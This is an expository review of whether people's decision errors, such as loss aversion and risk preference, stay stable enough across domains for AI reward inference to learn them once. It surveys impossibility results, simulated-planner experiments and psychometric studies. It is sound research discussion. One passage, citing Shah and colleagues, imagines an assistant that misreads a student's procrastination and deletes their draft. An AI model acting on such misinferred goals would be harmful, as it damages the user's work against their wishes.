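# Are human decision errors stable enough across domains to be learned once?

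## What it means to learn a person's errors once

Reward inference means estimating a person's goals from their behaviour. Computer scientists study it because an AI system has to find out what people want in order to help them, and most people cannot write that down in full. The main difficulty is that people make errors, often systematic ones, so their choices do not accurately reflect their goals. One proposal is to measure a person's errors on tasks where the researcher already knows the goal, then correct for those errors on all other tasks. This works only if the person makes the same errors on those other tasks.

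Suppose a woman declines a coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100, even though the flip pays $25 on average. One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Economists write the extra weight as a multiplier, λ. She declines if λ is above 1.5, because the $100 loss then weighs more than the $150 gain. A λ that high would be quite ordinary. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* and found a mean of 1.955. But the mean is a poor guide to any particular person. In surveys of 3,000 Americans with real money at stake, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning they were willing to accept gambles that lose money on average.

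The other explanation is that she has good reason to dislike the risk and is making no error in her reasoning. Suppose she has W dollars to last until payday, and each halving of that sum would hurt her as much as the one before (economists call this logarithmic utility). Declining is then her best choice whenever (W + 150)(W − 100) is less than W², which is true for any W below $300.

The right help depends on which explanation is correct. If her λ is a mistake by her own standards, an assistant that manages her money should take the flip, or at least show her that refusing a hundred such flips costs her $2,500 on average. If she is protecting her rent money, the assistant should decline it.

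Watching her for longer would settle part of this. After payday, the woman with logarithmic utility starts to accept, while the loss-averse woman keeps refusing. But someone who refuses at every level of wealth may be repeating a mistake, or may simply mind losing that much. Reck and Seibold (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, which studies German workers who time their retirement by the official retirement age. In their analysis, which effects of a pension reform count as welfare gains or losses depends on whether the workers' attachment to that reference point is a bias.

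### The planner and the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

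The more troubling pairs come from flipping signs. Let −p be the planner that treats any goal as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which means that a person who wants R and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like a person who wants the reverse of R and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The woman with the coin flip might want to protect her savings and be using good judgement, or she might want to lose them and be choosing badly. No record of her choices rules out the second explanation, even though nobody believes it. Adding tasks does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The ambiguity can also make an assistant perform badly, since whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the worst shortfall possible.

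Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not identify the true pair of planner p and reward function R. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines a planner that ignores goals with a person who has none. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person in fact does, which makes everybody perfectly rational. A believable account has to specify how forgetful or overconfident the person is in different situations, so it needs a much longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the result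 about (−p, −R) does not depend on it. All the simplicity results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has a very short program.

The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner or the goal that behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and remark that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Most reward inference adopts one without much discussion. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), standard methods treat behaviour as optimal apart from random noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for people who are still learning a task, but it too has to specify how the learner's choices improve.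 The noise assumption does badly with repeated errors. If a model gives the woman a 20% chance of slipping on one flip, it gives twenty slips in a row a chance of about one in a hundred trillion, so an observer using it would sooner infer that she does not want the money.

Transfer, the use of a bias estimated in one domain to interpret choices in another, seems to be a better-founded assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's own example suggests why. Alice is playing poker, holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that an onlooker could tell which explanation is right by watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards, although the onlooker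 would still be relying on normative assumptions.

Errors can be corrected in a similar way. An experimenter pays the woman by the point, so that more points are plainly better, and finds that she treats each lost point as if it were two, which makes her λ on this task 2. Later she turns down an investment with even chances of gaining G or losing L. Taken at face value, her refusal means that the gain was not worth the risk to her. Corrected for her λ, it means only that G was less than 2L, which is true of many investments she might be glad to own. Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn an entire planner this way, rather than a single multiplier. Either correction requires that she was really trying to earn points, and that what was learned from the task still holds when she makes decisions about her pension.

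### Kinds of stability

Researchers who call a bias stable can mean several things by it. The table gives made-up values of λ for four people.

| | Money gambles | Same gambles a year later | Insurance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Ben | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Chloe | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Dev | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
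| Rank correlation with money gambles (ρ) | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four people's loss aversion is very stable over time, with the same ranking and nearly the same numbers a year later, but it changes across domains. In insurance, the average λ is still 1.8, but the ranking from the gambles doesn't help predict who is most loss averse. An assistant that used Chloe's gambling figure to interpret her insurance choices would discount her worries about loss far too much. In health, everyone keeps their rank but everyone's λ doubles, so correcting Chloe's choices by her gambling figure of 2 would still leave each loss counted twice.

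The kind of stability that matters depends on the use. A ministry that adjusts the average answer to a survey needs level stability but not rank stability. An assistant that reinterprets one person's choices needs the size of that person's error to stay the same. The economist Kimball (2020) points out in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball* that financial advisers usually measure only where a client ranks in the population, although according to economic theory good advice requires the numerical value.

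People can also keep their rank on a real trait while their level changes. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, give the example of intelligence. People of the same age keep their order for decades, though a bad night's sleep or old age can lower everyone's performance. Psychologists usually judge stability by the correlation between a first test and a retest, which reflects only rank. For choices between lotteries, Mata and colleagues estimate this correlation at around 0.2 after five years, with a good deal of uncertainty, compared with around 0.5 for people's own descriptions of how willing they are to take risks.

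### Noise, agreement and common factors

A correlation of 0.2 may mean that people changed, or that the test is a bad one. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to noise. Independent noise in two measures widens the spread of each and adds nothing to what they have in common, so it pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The standard correction reverses this:

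true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Behavioural tasks, mostly choices between gambles, had an average reliability of 0.25 and an average correlation with one another of 0.20. Correcting for the low reliability raises this weak correlation to a strong one, 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.80.

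The 0.80 depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. The plausible range for reliability is 0.17 to 0.34, and at those two values the formula gives 1.18, which is impossible for a correlation, and 0.59. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agree, while a shared domain explained 11.2%. Behavioural tasks and self-reported willingness to take risks correlate at about 0.1 at best, and correcting for unreliability, with a reliability of 0.61 for the self-reports, raises this only to about 0.26. The corrected figures also apply to perfectly reliable measures, which nobody has. A system that has seen a person do one short task has only the noisy score, and can at most allow for the noise through shrinkage, which pulls the score towards the population average.

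In psychology, convergent validity is the degree to which measures of the same supposed trait agree. When it is low, it is unclear which bias to transfer to a second domain, because two tasks in the first domain give different answers. When many measures do agree, they may reflect a common factor, a single underlying quantity inferred from all the correlations at once. Mata and colleagues report that in intelligence testing, one general factor accounts for roughly half of the variation in performance across tasks. A factor like that for biases would be the best case for transfer, since a good estimate of one number would help in every domain.

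We still wouldn't know what the number measured. In most risk-taking tasks, according to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), random answers tend to look like risk seeking. Carelessness will therefore make two such tasks correlate in any group that mixes careful and careless people.

### Errors and tastes

Much of the evidence on stability concerns risk attitudes and discount rates (how steeply people mark down later rewards), which are only partly errors. For example, a person with high-interest debt is right to want money early. Present bias is a better candidate for an error. It is the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes, which makes them abandon their own plans when the time comes to act.

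Separating errors from preferences is hard even in the laboratory. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested three methods for doing so in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They count a choice as improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and calculated perfectly would choose differently. One of the methods, pattern matching, assumes that errors transfer between tasks. The researcher finds an error on tasks with a known right answer, sees the same pattern in risky choices, and concludes that the risky choices are errors too. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, had reasoned similarly. He found apparent loss aversion in tasks where nobody could lose anything, and it predicted the same people's behaviour with lotteries. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity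 comment* re-analysed his data and traced the match to the 75% of participants who had got comprehension questions wrong.

Bernheim and colleagues' riskless tasks asked people to choose between a fixed sum and a sum they had to work out, such as half of $30. The fixed sum was larger half of the time, but people chose it 64% of the time. In the matching lotteries, they chose the safe option 76% of the time. Pattern matching would therefore classify their caution with lotteries as a mistake. But when the experimenters stressed that the riskless tasks held no risk, or looked only at people who had understood them, the excess caution fell sharply in those tasks and did not change in the lotteries. Many participants had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles and applied their usual preference for safety. The researchers knew the right answer and measured a real departure from it, but that departure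 came largely from a preference. A system that corrected for it elsewhere would override what people want.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people the inconsistencies among their own choices and let them reconsider. The choices people settle on after reconsidering are better evidence of their preferences, but this method requires asking them, which reward inference was meant to avoid.

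Studies of risk and discounting still bear on whether errors transfer, but they need careful reading because a measured risk attitude is a taste plus an error. Suppose the two are independent and contribute equally to the differences between people. If tastes carry over perfectly across domains and errors do not carry over at all, the measured attitudes will correlate at 0.5. The correlation will also be 0.5 if errors carry over perfectly and tastes do not carry over at all. A middling correlation is therefore consistent with errors transferring completely or not at all, and one can infer much about the errors only from a correlation close to 1 or 0, after allowing for noise. Tasks with a demonstrably right answer provide better evidence when they are available. But researchers also use lottery choices and delayed payments to estimate λ and present bias, so a system that borrows those estimates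 inherits any instability in those measures.

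## Learning a simulated planner's bias from tasks with known goals

Researchers in reward inference first treated human error as random noise, and later wrote particular biases into their models by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid both approaches. They trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's whole planner on tasks with known goals, then used it to infer the goal on other tasks. Their paper is the clearest statement of the proposal to learn errors once, although all of their demonstrators were simulated.

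### Errors as noise

The usual noise model is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect. At β = 1, a person with two options picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more, and 88% if it is worth two.

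*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula by deriving it for a person who settles for a good enough result. Many patterns of choice would give that person the same average reward, and the formula describes the most random of these, so it adds no further assumption about how they choose. In practice, researchers often leave β at 1 or pick a value by rule of thumb, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

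Like the noise model in the coin-flip example, the formula misreads repeated errors. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A noise model gives no reason to think the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, rather than overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Researchers still use the model widely, according to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of their limits.

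### Biases written by hand

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such a model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their simulated agents could hold false beliefs and could discount hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and one-day steps, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because it values the $110 at only $55. Thirty days earlier, it prefers the $110, which it values at $3.44, to the $100, which it values at $3.23. A naive agent does not foresee this change in its preference, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and plans around it.

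In the main example from Evans and colleagues, an agent sets out for a vegetarian café and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The naive agent gives in and eats doughnuts, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid temptation. The model works backwards from the route, using Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of beliefs, tastes, discounting and noise by how well each explains it. From three outings, two ending at the doughnut chain and one at the café, the model inferred a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% also said the agent preferred the café. They were judging a fictional character, and the researchers did not measure the participants' own biases.

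This approach depends on the designer listing the right bias. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer that attributed the graduate student's behavior to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Two ways to learn the planner

In Shah and colleagues' version, the planner takes a world as well as a reward function. The observer knows this world, which includes the map and the probable result of each action. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result still applies, so the observer also has to make some assumptions.

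The first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This rules out a planner that behaves arbitrarily from one map to the next, but it doesn't rule out the sign-flipped explanation, because someone could pursue the opposite of their goals in the same way on every map. So Shah and colleagues also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the demonstrator's goals on some of the tasks.

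Their network imitates value iteration, a standard method for computing the best policy. Value iteration repeats the following update until the numbers settle:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

An action's value is its immediate reward r plus the value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over the situations s′ it might lead to. T gives the probability of each s′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The network performs ten rounds of a similar calculation with adjustable weights, so it can represent planners that are short-sighted or that misjudge probabilities. The network is also differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. Gradient descent uses those calculations to improve the predictions in small steps.

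On the tasks with known rewards, the first algorithm holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the network, given the map and the reward, reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. It then freezes the weights and, on the tasks with unknown rewards, adjusts the reward of each location until the network again reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. If the network has learned a bias toward nearby rewards, it can reproduce a detour to a small reward without the algorithm assigning that reward the highest value.

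The second algorithm is given no rewards and assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It generates maps and rewards, computes the best policy for each, and trains the network to plan optimally. It then makes an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards as if the demonstrator were optimal. Finally, it adjusts the network's weights and the estimated rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour, with only the optimal starting point to protect against the sign-flipped explanation.

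### How much of the reward they recovered

The tasks were gridworlds, simple maps of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time and sometimes slips sideways. Each had 14×14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Besides an optimal agent, Shah and colleagues simulated five biased ones:

- naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, as in the doughnut example;
- a myopic agent, which plans only a few steps ahead;
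- an overconfident agent, which underrates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties;
- an underconfident agent, which takes long detours around them.

They also made a noisy version of each of the six, using the Boltzmann formula. For every agent they had 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The first algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. To score a method, they ran an optimal planner on the inferred rewards and measured the true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

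For comparison, they trained the same network on either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent and used it on every agent. The table gives average scores over all twelve agents, and the last two columns give separate averages for the agents without noise and those with noise.

| Method | All agents | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
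| Learn from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learn jointly, optimal start | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Learn jointly, no optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of the margin has to do with noise. For agents without noise, assuming optimality did just as well as learning from 7,000 known rewards, although five of those six agents were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an agent in these grids only needs to find the best square and stay on it, which most biased agents eventually do. A researcher who knew only which agents were noisy, and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly, would have averaged 85.7%. Almost all of the remaining gain came from one family of biased agents, the noisy naive and sophisticated ones. For these, learning from known rewards recovered more than 98%, compared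 with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

The bottom row illustrates the impossibility result. Without the optimal start, joint learning recovered almost nothing about the agents' goals. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted behaviour better than any other method for all twelve agents. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of moves, against 62% for learning from known rewards. Accurate prediction of someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned their goals.

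The network was also an imperfect planner. Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of an optimal agent, smoothed so that gradient descent would still work. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact model recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered about 87%. Although the exact model assumes optimal behavior, it still recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% for the biased agents without noise. It did very badly on some of the noisy ones, recovering under 9% for the plain Boltzmann agent. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, and recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what is already known about human biases.

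### Transfer by construction

That drawback now looks temporary. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. On the same gridworlds, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent. It also worked on simulated robot tasks where the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. They prove that, given enough data, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided the behaviour it meets in use comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in its training data.

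Shah and colleagues' experiment met this requirement by construction, because each simulated agent used a single planner with fixed settings on all 8,000 grids. The grids with known rewards differed from the others only in where the walls and rewards happened to be. The experiment could show whether a network recovers a planner that is the same everywhere, but it could not show that people have such a planner. Showing that would have required, at a minimum, some agents that planned differently on the two sets of grids, for example by looking further ahead when more was at stake.

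Shah and colleagues call the assumption that a demonstrator has the same bias across many tasks "very strong". They find it reasonable for variations of one task, but think people probably have different biases on different tasks, because they may use domain-specific rules of thumb. This concern applies to choosing a pension and betting on a coin flip, which are hardly variations of one task.

### Mistakes that reveal goals

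If planners did transfer, an observer could learn from people's mistakes as well as correct for them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) showed that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly.

One of their examples is a simulated driver in traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much she cares about speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about her preferences from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot she swings out to overtake and leaves the road, so an observer can tell which is true of her. With four possible sets of preferences, watching the three-step driver supplied half of the information needed to identify the right one, compared with less than 1% from watching the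 seven-step driver.

Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrationality by altering one part of the value iteration formula at a time, and tested them on small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of the eight, some degree of the bias made the person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, which includes loss aversion.

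They also proved that Boltzmann noise can be far more informative than perfect choice. Suppose option A is always better than option B, and an observer wants to know by how much. A rational person picks A every time, whatever the size of the gap. A person with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is half a unit and 88% of the time if it is two units, so the observer can infer the gap from the frequency. But a person with β = 4 and a gap of half a unit also picks A 88% of the time. The observer therefore needs to know β already to infer the gap, and would have to learn it from some other task.

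In the simulations, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Assuming Boltzmann noise could be worse than making no inference at all. This is encouraging for transfer, since the kind of bias might carry over between domains even when its size does not. It does not help if the kind of bias changes, as when a person is short-sighted in one domain and overcautious in another.

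### Tests with people

Chan and colleagues used simulations because an experimenter cannot choose which irrationality a person will have, and cannot check an inference about what the person wants against an independent record. Researchers who study people usually get around the second problem by assigning them a goal in a game.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They assumed that players make mistakes because they misunderstand the game's physics, and that each player's mistaken beliefs stay fixed. From landings at nine known sites, they estimated the physics under which each player's actions would have made sense, which was a slower version of the game. Their software then replaced each command with one that would have the effect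 the player expected. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Correcting for the learned errors therefore helped real people, but in the same game with the same controls. They tested the inference of unknown rewards only on simulated users.

In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to correct the steering of a simulated car on its way to an orange ball. A path-planning program supplied the correct steering. Some people steered too much or too little, and some steered too early or too late. A network that learned each person's style improved their corrections by 63% on a drive it had not trained on. Schrum and colleagues assumed that people give corrections predictably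 across different tasks, but all of their tasks were drives in one simulator.

The closest test of the proposal is a small study by Ghosal and colleagues. Seven people were each given five reward functions to pursue in a gridworld. They demonstrated routes using slippery controls and said which of two routes was better. For each reward function, the researchers estimated the person's β, a measure of how noisy their choices are, from the other four and used it to infer the fifth. With demonstrations, this worked better than setting β to 1. With comparisons, it made little difference because people made hardly any mistakes. The goal changed between estimating β and using it, as the proposal requires, but the map, the controls and the stakes were much the same. And because β measures only noise, the study provides little evidence about whether a particular bias carries over.

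They also simulated agents with a fixed bias and calculated which β fitted best under many reward functions. The best-fitting β hardly changed for myopic agents but varied considerably for optimistic agents, who overrate their chances of a good outcome. A bias can therefore be stable while the β used to summarise it changes from task to task.

A separate difficulty is that, outside a game, an observer may not know the results of a person's choices, and so may be unable to tell whether the person is biased. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail. The user has a fixed bias: they register a success as a success with probability u, and mistake a failure for a success with probability v. An option with success rate μ then looks to them like one with success rate uμ + v(1 − μ). If u is 1 and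 v is 0.2, an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had those higher rates would behave identically, however long the observer watched. For confirmation bias, where people discount bad news about options they already favour, Biechy and colleagues prove that a system can detect the bias by making an option fail several times in a row, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. They tested the idea in simulations and on a language model, but not on people.

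None of the three studies with people measured someone's errors in one domain and used them to infer goals in another. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on being able to "incept" a reward function into a person's head, and leave open how to do without it. An experimenter can do this in a gridworld by announcing what each coloured square is worth, but nobody can assign a person a goal for their retirement or medical care. To learn the errors people make in those decisions, a system would have to measure them in another domain.

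## Thirty-nine measures of risk-taking in the same people

Researchers have devised dozens of measures of people's willingness to take risks and often use them interchangeably, so risk-taking is a good place to check whether a measurement from one setting holds in another. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 of these measures to the same 1,507 adults. The measures mix tastes with errors, but a system that borrows an estimate of loss aversion from a laboratory task needs at least that estimate to hold in other settings.

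### Self-descriptions, activities and paid tasks

The participants were healthy people aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and most spent eight hours on the study. They earned a fixed 120 Swiss francs or 80 euros, plus a bonus of 15 francs or 10 euros that could double or disappear, depending on how they did in one randomly chosen task.

Twenty-two of the measures were self-descriptions. Some covered people's general willingness to take risks, and others covered impulsiveness or a taste for thrills. Six came from the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, which Weber, Blais and Betz introduced in 2002. People rate how likely they would be to do particular things, such as go white-water rafting when the river is high. They get separate scores for investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life, so the same person can score high on recreation and low on investment.

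Another eight measures were self-reports of risky activities, including drinking, smoking, drug use and gambling. The last nine came from eight behavioural tasks, seven of which paid real money. In one, participants pumped up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump until they stopped or it burst. In others, they chose between lotteries, turned over cards or reacted to traffic scenes.

After removing the effects of age, sex and city, Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 among self-descriptions, 0.18 among reported activities and only 0.08 among tasks. Self-descriptions and tasks correlated at 0.06. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the minimum correlation for accepting that two measures capture the same thing.

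They also ranked everyone from 1 to 1,507 on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. The more the measures agree, the more widely these averages spread, because the same people rank near the top each time. For self-descriptions, the standard deviation of the averages was 116 ranks larger than random ordering would produce. For tasks it was only 32 ranks larger, and the overall pattern was almost the same as a random one.

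### A general factor that leaves out the tasks

To look for a common factor, Frey and colleagues fitted a bifactor model, which splits each person's score on a measure into three parts:

score = a × R + b × F + remainder

R is a general willingness to take risks that can affect every measure. F is a narrower factor that affects only some of them, such as those about health. The weights a and b differ between measures, and the model forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so F captures only variation that R does not explain. An initial analysis suggested which measures belonged together, and a second tested how well that grouping fit the data.

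They did find a general factor, R. All the factors together explained 31% of the variation in the measures. R alone explained about 19%, or 61% of what the factors explained together, whereas the general factor in intelligence testing explains roughly half of the total variation. R substantially influenced many self-descriptions and reported activities, but had little or no influence on the tasks. Six of the seven narrower factors covered health, finance, recreation, impulsiveness, traffic and work. The seventh linked several of the lottery tasks, and was the only factor to capture much that tasks had in common. When the researchers doubled the threshold for including a measure, the model explained 53% of the variation in the 13 measures that remained, but none of them were tasks.

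Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants repeated the whole set. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for self-descriptions, 0.65 for activities and 0.46 for tasks. R was more stable than nearly all the individual measures, at 0.85. But the factor combining the lotteries was little more stable than the separate lotteries. Combining measures normally cancels out independent noise, so this suggests that part of what the lotteries shared was temporary. Frey and colleagues also suggest that the lottery factor may reflect a passing state.

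R is therefore a stable trait that predicts how people describe themselves and what they report doing, but not how they choose in a laboratory task. It is also only a relative score, so it does not give a value of λ for correcting anyone's choices.

### Parameters that change with the task

Low correlations between tasks do not by themselves rule out a fixed planner. Prospect theory, the standard model of choice with biases, has several parameters, including λ and another for how far people overweight small probabilities. Suppose Ana has a much higher λ than Ben and overweights small probabilities much more. Ana will look more cautious than Ben when a task involves losses, and bolder when it offers a small chance of a big prize. Their order reverses even though their parameters stay the same. Fitting the parameters is supposed to account for such differences between tasks. A system would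 carry the fitted parameters to a new domain, so if they also differ from task to task, it has nothing stable to transfer.

Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, ran this test on six methods from the same Basel–Berlin project. The amount of risk participants took, their ranking against one another and their fitted prospect-theory parameters all varied across methods. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) reports that this variation remained after Pedroni and colleagues controlled for measurement error and numeracy. People's choices also did not consistently fit either prospect theory or expected utility theory, which assumes no such biases.

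A change of strategy harms transfer more than a change in a parameter. A man whose only rule is never to risk more than $50 on a coin flip would accept a flip that wins $60 or loses $40, which implies a λ below 1.5. He would refuse one that wins $300 or loses $100, which implies a λ above 3. No single λ describes him, but a fitting program will still return one, and its value will depend on the stakes the experimenter used.

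Holzmeister and Stefan ran their own experiment with 198 students in Innsbruck. Each student did four tasks in random order, and all four offered a risk-neutral person about €12 on average. In one task, students collected boxes worth 50 cents each, knowing that one of the hundred boxes held a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. In the other three they chose from lists of lotteries or between a lottery and a sure sum. The researchers summarised each student's caution by a number φ in the utility function

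u(x) = x^(1−φ) / (1 − φ)

At φ = 0 a person cares only about the average payoff, and a higher φ means more caution. (At φ = 1 the function becomes logarithmic.) Each choice is compatible with a range of φ values, so Holzmeister and Stefan checked whether the ranges from each pair of tasks overlapped. On average, they overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random. The real results looked much like those of simulated students whose choice in each task was drawn independently from the whole group's choices in that task. Simulated students with a stable φ and moderate noise were clearly more consistent than the real students. The correlations between tasks in the real data were positive but weak, ranging from 0.22 to 0.37.

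The group's average φ also varied, from 0.39 in one task to 0.84 in another. Suppose an assistant has to choose for someone between a sure €40,000 and an even chance of €10,000 or €100,000. With a φ of 0.39, the gamble is worth about €46,000 to that person, so the assistant should take it. With a φ of 0.84, it is worth about €35,000, so the assistant should refuse. Even a ministry that needed only the population average would have to know which task's estimate to use.

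After each task the students rated how risky their choice had been. On average, they gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Neither numeracy nor comprehension of the tasks predicted consistency. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that people who knowingly take different risks should not count as inconsistent. The students' awareness does make confusion a less likely explanation for the differences. But all four tasks paid in euros, and it is hard to think of a goal that would justify more caution in one format than in another. Whether or not the students count as inconsistent, the φ from one task would be wrong for the next.

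Presentation alone can have a large effect on risk-taking. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that when people choose between a risky and a safe option, the share picking the risky one differs by 18.7 percentage points on average depending on whether they read the odds, which they rarely can outside the laboratory, or learn them by sampling outcomes.

### The same comparison in 57 samples

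Frey and colleagues studied young adults in two cities. Bagaïni and colleagues covered a much wider population by combining raw data from 33 long-running surveys, which they divided into 57 samples by country. Their measures fall into the same three types. From the samples with at least two measures, they calculated 65,432 correlations between measures, separately for men and women and for each age group. The overall average was 0.17.

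| Average correlation | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Among self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Among reported activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Among tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-descriptions with activities | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Self-descriptions with tasks | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Activities with tasks | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Stability** | **Six-month retest** | **Estimated reliability** |
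| Self-descriptions | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported activities | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Both studies found that measures of the same type agree weakly and measures of different types hardly agree. For agreement between self-descriptions and tasks, Bagaïni and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.15 is higher than the rough 0.1 in their summary, and correcting it for noise gives 0.38 rather than 0.26. That is still a weak basis for predicting someone's choices from a questionnaire.

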